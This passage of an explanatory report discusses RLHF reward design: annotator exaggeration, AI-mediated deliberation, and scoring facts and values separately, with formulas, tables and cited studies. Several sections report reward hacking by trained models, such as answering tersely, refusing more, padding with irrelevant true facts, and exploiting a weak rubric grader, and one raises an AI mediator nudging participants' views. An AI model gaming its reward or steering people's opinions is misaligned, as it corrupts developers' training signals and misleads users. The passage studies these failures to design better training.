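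Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea in a proposed RLHF method that leaves annotators only a small incentive to lie. The method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator and takes medians of the estimates, with extra caution where there is little data. Under their assumptions, the trained model approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of annotators and labels grow.

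Medians work well when tastes are spread evenly around the average, but they can fail to reflect the interests of a few people with a great deal at stake. In the college advice example, including the information on Pell Grants had an average benefit of 3.2 units per user but a median of −1, so a developer using the median would leave it out. A rule that excludes exaggerated claims will also exclude large claims that are true, which helps explain why protecting against lying can lose so much of the benefit. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, a panel of 100 would get 1% of the best average benefit, though typical losses could be much smaller.

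The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly because adding up the strength of people's preferences could reward those who dramatically overstate them, a risk noted in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay on the system. But the machine predicts rankings from what people write, so a participant could still exaggerate in the text. Exaggeration may work especially well in critiques. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement but 36% in the revision that followed the critiques. Participants in the experiments had little reason to exaggerate, because no policy or product depended on the wording.

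Discussion may discourage some exaggeration, since people have to give reasons that others can question. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that asking about real choices makes it harder for participants to invent values, though they expect this to work only with participants who mean well. An organised campaign could coach its members on what to say.

### Conformity, cost and the influence of the mediator

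A group may also converge because its members give in to the majority. After using the Habermas Machine, people were more likely to move towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in about 30% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Participants wrote in private and almost never reported unwanted pressure, which makes simple conformity less likely. But they may not have noticed any pressure, and there is no agreed correct answer to show whether the majority had the better view. Asking people again in private a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted.

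Private writing also reduces the advantage of confident speakers, who can dominate a conversation, but it may favor confident writers. According to the essay on the Habermas Machine, the model could predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to express their views or who don't write in standard English. Their predicted votes would still count equally in the simulated election but might not match the votes they would have cast.

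Cost is a more practical obstacle. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work but leaves participants with as much to read and write as before. A group of five needs about 15 minutes for one question, which costs $25 if each person earns the $20 an hour that Li, Qian and colleagues paid. Deliberating over 20,000 prompts would cost $500,000 before any other expenses, about as much as Lambert's example of a small labelling contract. Developers could instead have panels discuss a few dozen principles and the cases that divide annotators most.

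Asking fewer questions would also leave money to recruit more people. A random panel of 200 can estimate the population's view to within about 7 percentage points. The essay suggests that 1,000 people could deliberate at 100 virtual tables, with the machine merging the tables' statements in stages. This is a reasonable idea, but each merger could lose a minority view, and the experiments tested only groups of up to five.

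The AI may also push people towards its own opinions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned and found no significant relationship, though this doesn't rule out a small effect. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with earlier deliberative polls on the same policy questions. About 44% of participants said that talking to the model had changed their views. Across 65 questions, the average changes correlated with those in the polls, including among people of the same party.

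That is somewhat reassuring, because the models tended to move people's views in the same directions as discussion with other people had. But a correlation doesn't rule out a large push on a few questions, and those might be the ones a developer cares about most. A developer that both runs the mediator and trains on its output could repeat some of the discussions with human mediators or another company's model, and check whether the panels reach the same conclusions.

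## Training with separate signals for facts and for values

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer, so judgments of fact and value must eventually be combined. For an answer about a medicine, one score might record whether the dose is within the leaflet's limit, and another whether the answer is as warm as a panel thinks it should be. If developers keep these scores separate until the last step, they know which part of the final score came from checking facts and which from people's values, and they can correct one without collecting the other again.

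### From one answer to two scores

A full version of such a pipeline would have five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, which are short statements that someone could check one at a time. It sets aside everything else, such as tone and layout.
2. A router sends "the limit is 6 grams" to a checker and "you deserve a rest" to people.
3. The checker looks for evidence on each claim and marks it as supported or unsupported.
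4. Annotators or a panel judge the other qualities. Ideally they read a copy with the errors corrected, so that a wrong dose doesn't affect their opinion of the tone.
5. A formula combines the results into one reward.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used tools for splitting text into claims and checking them. FActScore breaks biographies into single facts and checks each one. VeriScore also works on other topics, extracts only verifiable claims, and compares them with web search results.

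### Two ways to combine the scores

Let F be the share of an answer's claims that the checker supports, and V the annotators' score for everything else, both between 0 and 1. One option is a weighted sum:

R = w × F + V

The other is a threshold t that an answer must reach before style counts at all:

R = V if F ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

In the earlier paracetamol example, answer A makes one claim, the correct limit of 4 grams, and annotators score its curt style 0.3. Answer B makes four claims, of which only the limit of 6 grams is wrong, and annotators score its friendly style 0.9.

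| | A (4 grams, blunt) | B (6 grams, friendly) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual score F | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Style score V | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Weighted sum with w = 1 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| Threshold with t = 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

The weighted sum picks the dangerous answer, as it would for any w below 2.4. The threshold picks the safe one, but only if t is above 0.75. The dangerous answer can win partly because F treats the dose as one of four equal claims, with the same weight as the advice to drink water.

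Thresholds also have drawbacks. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently, an answer with one claim passes a threshold of 1 in 95% of cases and an answer with 20 claims in only 36%, which rewards the model for saying very little. A threshold can also stop the model from learning. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. If every answer fails, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing, even if one was nearly right. A sensible compromise would be to apply a threshold to claims that could hurt someone and a weighted sum to the rest.

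### Preference pairs ranked by accuracy

Developers were collecting separate judgments well before 2025. For its chatbot Sparrow (2022), DeepMind asked people which answer they preferred. In separate tasks, people judged whether an answer broke a particular rule and whether the quoted evidence supported the answer. Wu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the irrelevant, false and incomplete parts of long answers, then trained a reward model for each kind of fault and combined the scores in a weighted sum.

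Other researchers replaced human judgments of factual accuracy with automated ones. Tian and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers, ranked them with FActScore, and used the resulting pairs for DPO. FLAME (2024) added a router, which Amatya and colleagues describe as a classifier that identifies prompts requiring factual answers. For those prompts, FLAME ranks answers by the share of their claims that are correct. For other prompts, it ranks them by how well they follow instructions.

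Ranking by accuracy alone tends to make answers worse in other ways. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each prompt and picked the pair with the largest difference in accuracy. The two had to be within about 10% of each other in length, because accurate answers are often shorter and the model would otherwise learn from DPO to be brief. Fine-tuning and DPO raised the share of correct claims from 45% to 68%, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, chose the new answers over the original model's only 38% of the time.

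Amatya and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rebuilt FLAME. They confirmed that it improves accuracy on biographies, but not that it does so without reducing helpfulness. The original won 51% of comparisons against a model trained without the factual steps, while their version won 38%. Some of the difference may come from the reward models, which they had to replace because FLAME's developers never released them.

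### Adding factual checks to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system that comes close to the full pipeline. It starts with the score from ArmoRM, an ordinary preference reward model, and adds the results of whichever checks a router selects:

r(x, y) = λ × (preference score) + Σ wᵢ × (result of check i)

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. One check covers facts, and the other covers instructions that code can test, such as a word limit. To reduce the number of searches, the factual check covers only claims that differ between two answers. For the paracetamol pair, that would mainly be the dose.

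On the chat part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose from about 56% with ArmoRM alone to 73% with checks by GPT-4o mini. When GPT-4o mini only scored each answer, without the checking steps, accuracy was 55%, so the procedure mattered more than having a second model. The checker did slightly better from memory than with a search engine, perhaps because searches returned irrelevant pages. But a checker working from memory will approve any mistake it shares with the model it is checking.

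Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model by DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward system picked the best and worst of each eight for training. The checks in this experiment used small open models.

| How the researchers chose the training pairs | TriviaQA (trivia) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | IFEval (instructions) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
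|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 5.2 |
| Preference score only | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 6.0 |
| Preference score plus checks | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 6.1 |

Training on preferences alone made the model worse at trivia, and adding the checks prevented this without hurting conversation. When other models wrote the answers, the checks again helped with trivia, but scores on misconceptions and conversation were slightly lower than with preferences alone.

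#### One question at a time

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used written comments to separate the reasons for people's preferences. NVIDIA's annotators had described the strengths and weaknesses of about 80,000 answers. A language model turned these comments into yes-or-no judgments on named principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each judgment. The researchers kept a judgment only if the other annotators' comments on that answer contained a similar principle. This reduced the number of principles from 1.2 million to about 100,000.

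They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfied a given principle. They compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on overall preferences between the same answers. The new model scored 83.6% on the full RM-Bench, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 78.5%. On JudgeBench, a similar test, their scores were 76.3% and 68.9%. The new model's largest advantage on RM-Bench, 81% to 64%, was on the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. It did slightly worse than the Bradley-Terry model on the easy pairs.

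This is good evidence that naming the question helps a reward model ignore style, but the new model had the advantage of being given the principle that fitted each part of a test best. When the researchers gave it "accuracy of information" every time, its lead shrank to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. On pairs in which people had agreed that only one answer contained incorrect information, the Bradley-Terry model was slightly better, at 91.5% against 89.4%.

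Developers may also want to keep different tastes apart. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to infer which qualities, such as style and tone, likely explained each label. They kept the mix of these qualities constant over several rounds of training by instructing the model which ones to aim for in each answer. This reduced the usual drift towards the most popular style. The method doesn't check facts, but it could provide the value signal in a pipeline that handles facts and values separately.

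### Rubrics and long answers

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, each with a weight. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

R = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights)

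Bad features have negative weights, but the formula uses the absolute value of each weight. Suppose a rubric for the paracetamol question gives 3 points for stating a limit, 2 for suggesting rest or water and 1 for sympathy. A scores 3/6 = 0.5 and B scores 6/6 = 1. Adding a criterion worth −4 for stating a dangerous dose raises the maximum to 10. A receives the 4 points and B does not, so A now scores 7/10 and B scores 6/10.

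Criteria of this last kind are rare. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward answers for including something, and under 9% went to criteria that depend on claims being true or on leaving something out. They trained a model on medical questions with a strong grader. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, but similar judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less relevant, and their rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers haven't yet tested whether adding negative criteria would prevent this.

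For long factual answers, Chen and colleagues tried a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

In this formula T is the number of claims and F the number that VeriScore supports. The three parts reward accuracy, detail and relevance. Answers in the wrong format get −1, so the formula combines a threshold with a weighted sum, although the threshold concerns format and not facts. These are averages over six tests:

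| Parts of the reward | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | Judge preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

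Without the relevance part, the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

These gains may be fragile. Amatya and colleagues reran this method with about a tenth of the original training steps, and the share of correct claims rose by only one to three points. They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with five factuality methods, including this one and FLAME, and none improved it substantially. They ran each method only once and at a small scale, so the methods might do better at full scale.

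Laboratories' reports from 2026 mostly describe separating signals by task rather than within a single answer. In the NVIDIA and DeepSeek reports discussed earlier, programs check mathematics and code, while reward models or rubrics handle conversation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists Xiaomi among companies whose reports support using several kinds of reward. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, one group found that combining verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. When signals are separated by task, the paracetamol question is still graded as conversation, with no separate check of the dose unless someone writes a rubric that includes one.

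### Rewarding honest confidence

None of these rewards encourages a model to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give a confidence q with each answer and added the Brier rule to its reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

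p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being correct, and the reward is then p². This reward is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by sacrificing accuracy for calibration. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct gets an average reward of 0.49, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09.

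Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier rule, such answers could still score higher than uncertain ones. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and an honestly stated confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0.

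The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, after grouping answers by confidence.

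| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier rule nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Instructing the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On mathematics, the rule cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. Calibration carried over only partly to new subjects, where the error was still 0.21, meaning that confidence was off by about 21 percentage points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

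Later work such as *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward. It addresses the kind of overconfidence that would remain after separating facts from taste. But it needs a correct answer to compare with, so it can only help with the factual half of the pipeline.

### How separation fails

#### Opinions that reach the checker

An answer might include the opinion that adults should put up with a mild headache. If the claim splitter classifies this as a factual claim, the checker will search the web for evidence. It may find a columnist who agrees and mark the claim as supported. If it finds nothing, VeriScore gives the opinion the same label as a false claim. Training on such results would push the model towards giving opinions that are common online, or away from giving any at all.

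Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team each read the same 300 items that VeriScore had extracted, and they agreed that 24 (8%) weren't claims. Some of the 24 may have been sentence fragments rather than opinions, so the 8% is only a rough guide to how many extracted items are opinions.

Routing whole prompts is also difficult. If Peng and colleagues' router had always chosen the right check, accuracy would have risen by 2 to 4 points with GPT-4o mini. With the much smaller Llama3-8B, it would have risen by 13 points on RM-Bench and 20 on JudgeBench. Chen and colleagues found that a language model couldn't reliably pick out the fact-seeking prompts from real conversations, so they generated 7,000 artificial ones. This makes training cleaner but leaves out mixed prompts, which most need separate signals for facts and values.

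The best remedy is probably a capable router that can send a doubtful sentence to both the checker and the panel, with people auditing a sample of its decisions. Developers can also train the splitter. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) rewards a model for producing claims that lead to correct verdicts and meet a quality checklist. A developer could add a checklist item on whether people who knew all the facts would still disagree about the claim.

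#### Saying less, or adding safe facts

A model can avoid mistakes by saying almost nothing. Amatya and colleagues tested five methods, including FAITH, which rewards short answers to trivia questions. When they asked the FAITH-trained model for biographies, its very brief replies averaged 0.4 correct claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. FAITH still had the highest share of correct claims of any method.

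Refusing to answer has a similar effect. On SimpleQA, a set of hard trivia questions, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18% to 22% with FLAME. But it also declined more questions, and its accuracy over the whole set didn't improve.

How often a model should decline to answer depends partly on values. Another of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, so the model should decline whenever p is below two-thirds. That threshold may suit questions about drug doses, but it seems too cautious for pub quizzes.

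Rewarding detail makes models less terse but encourages padding. About two-fifths of the long answers in the study, from the untrained model as well as the trained ones, included true but irrelevant claims. Chen and colleagues' accuracy term also slightly favours longer answers because it adds 1 to T. It gives 1/2 = 0.5 to the paracetamol answer with one correct claim, and 3/5 = 0.6 to the one with three correct claims and a dangerous dose.

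Amatya and colleagues suggest giving credit only for claims that are both relevant and supported, and reporting accuracy together with the number of claims and refusals. In a related approach, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance, and adds a preference score for readability and a penalty for excessive length.

#### Checkers that make mistakes

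Among the claims in the 300-claim audit on which both readers agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many of its rejections were therefore true statements for which it had found no evidence, and a strict threshold would penalize them. The choice of source also matters. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points.

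A grader's mistakes do more damage when a model learns to exploit them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and had three stronger models review its decisions. Early in training on medical questions, all three reviewers rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. The grader often gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a point that the answer only implied. With a stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

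*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two positions may be compatible, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, while a model can learn to exploit a grader that always makes the same mistake. Developers therefore need to know what kinds of mistakes a grader makes as well as how many.

Besides using a better checker, developers can have a different checker review samples during training and stop training when its scores level off. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a separate reviewer. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure closely followed the reviewers' scores and stopped improving at about the same time.

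#### Weights that no source can settle

Coyne acknowledges that separating factual judgments from value judgments doesn't settle how to weigh them. In Chen and colleagues' results with all three parts, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11 correct claims to the average answer but made the judge prefer the original model. They consider two of their settings reasonable, one for people who want direct answers and the other for people who want more background, and no experiment could show which people ought to want.

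Equal weights can also favor one signal over another. Peng and colleagues set all their weights to 1.0. If style scores in such a system mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.6 while factual scores were 0 or 1, facts would decide nearly every comparison. In *RLBFF*, each training prompt comes with one principle, so each principle's weight depends on how often annotators mentioned it.

The best remedy is to base the weights on the panel's judgments. A developer could show panel members pairs of answers that differ by a known error and a known amount of warmth, and find the point at which their preference switches. That point would probably differ between a drug dose and a film's release date, so the pipeline needs different weights for different kinds of claims. The developer should publish these weights and test how much changing them changes the trained model.

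### Comparing split and pooled labels

No study appears to have tested whether separating factual signals from value signals makes trained models better when everything else is held equal. Wu and colleagues came close in 2023, when they had the same group of annotators mark faults in long answers and give overall preferences. The model trained on the separate faults did better, but it also received more detailed information about where each answer went wrong. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the model learned from the same pool of answers, but only one had a factual checker.

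Wang and colleagues trained two models on the same prompts. The model trained on separate principles scored 55.6 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, compared with 47.5 for the model trained on pooled preferences and 44.0 before training. But the principles came from written comments, which contain more information than a choice, and the reward model that applied them generated reasoning before giving a score, while the pooled reward model didn't. The tests also measured general quality, not accuracy.

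A fair comparison would need to separate the benefit of keeping judgments apart from the benefit of knowing more. It could use four sets of labels for the same pairs of answers:

| | One overall choice | Separate judgments of accuracy and style |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators see only the two answers | Ordinary preference labels | Separation without extra information |
| Annotators also see a checker's findings | Extra information without separation | Both |

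The 40,000 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* would be a good starting point, since three to five people judged each one and gave brief reasons. Researchers would need new labels for at least some pairs, with different people judging accuracy and style so that one impression doesn't affect the other. They could first weight the separate scores to reproduce the overall choices as closely as possible, because otherwise a change in priorities could look like a benefit of separating the scores. They would then train several models on each set, check their answers against sources at similar levels of detail, and have a new panel judge the style.

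If the separate judgments produced better models in both rows, they would be worth their extra cost. If only the checker's findings made a difference, developers could keep the single label and give annotators better tools.
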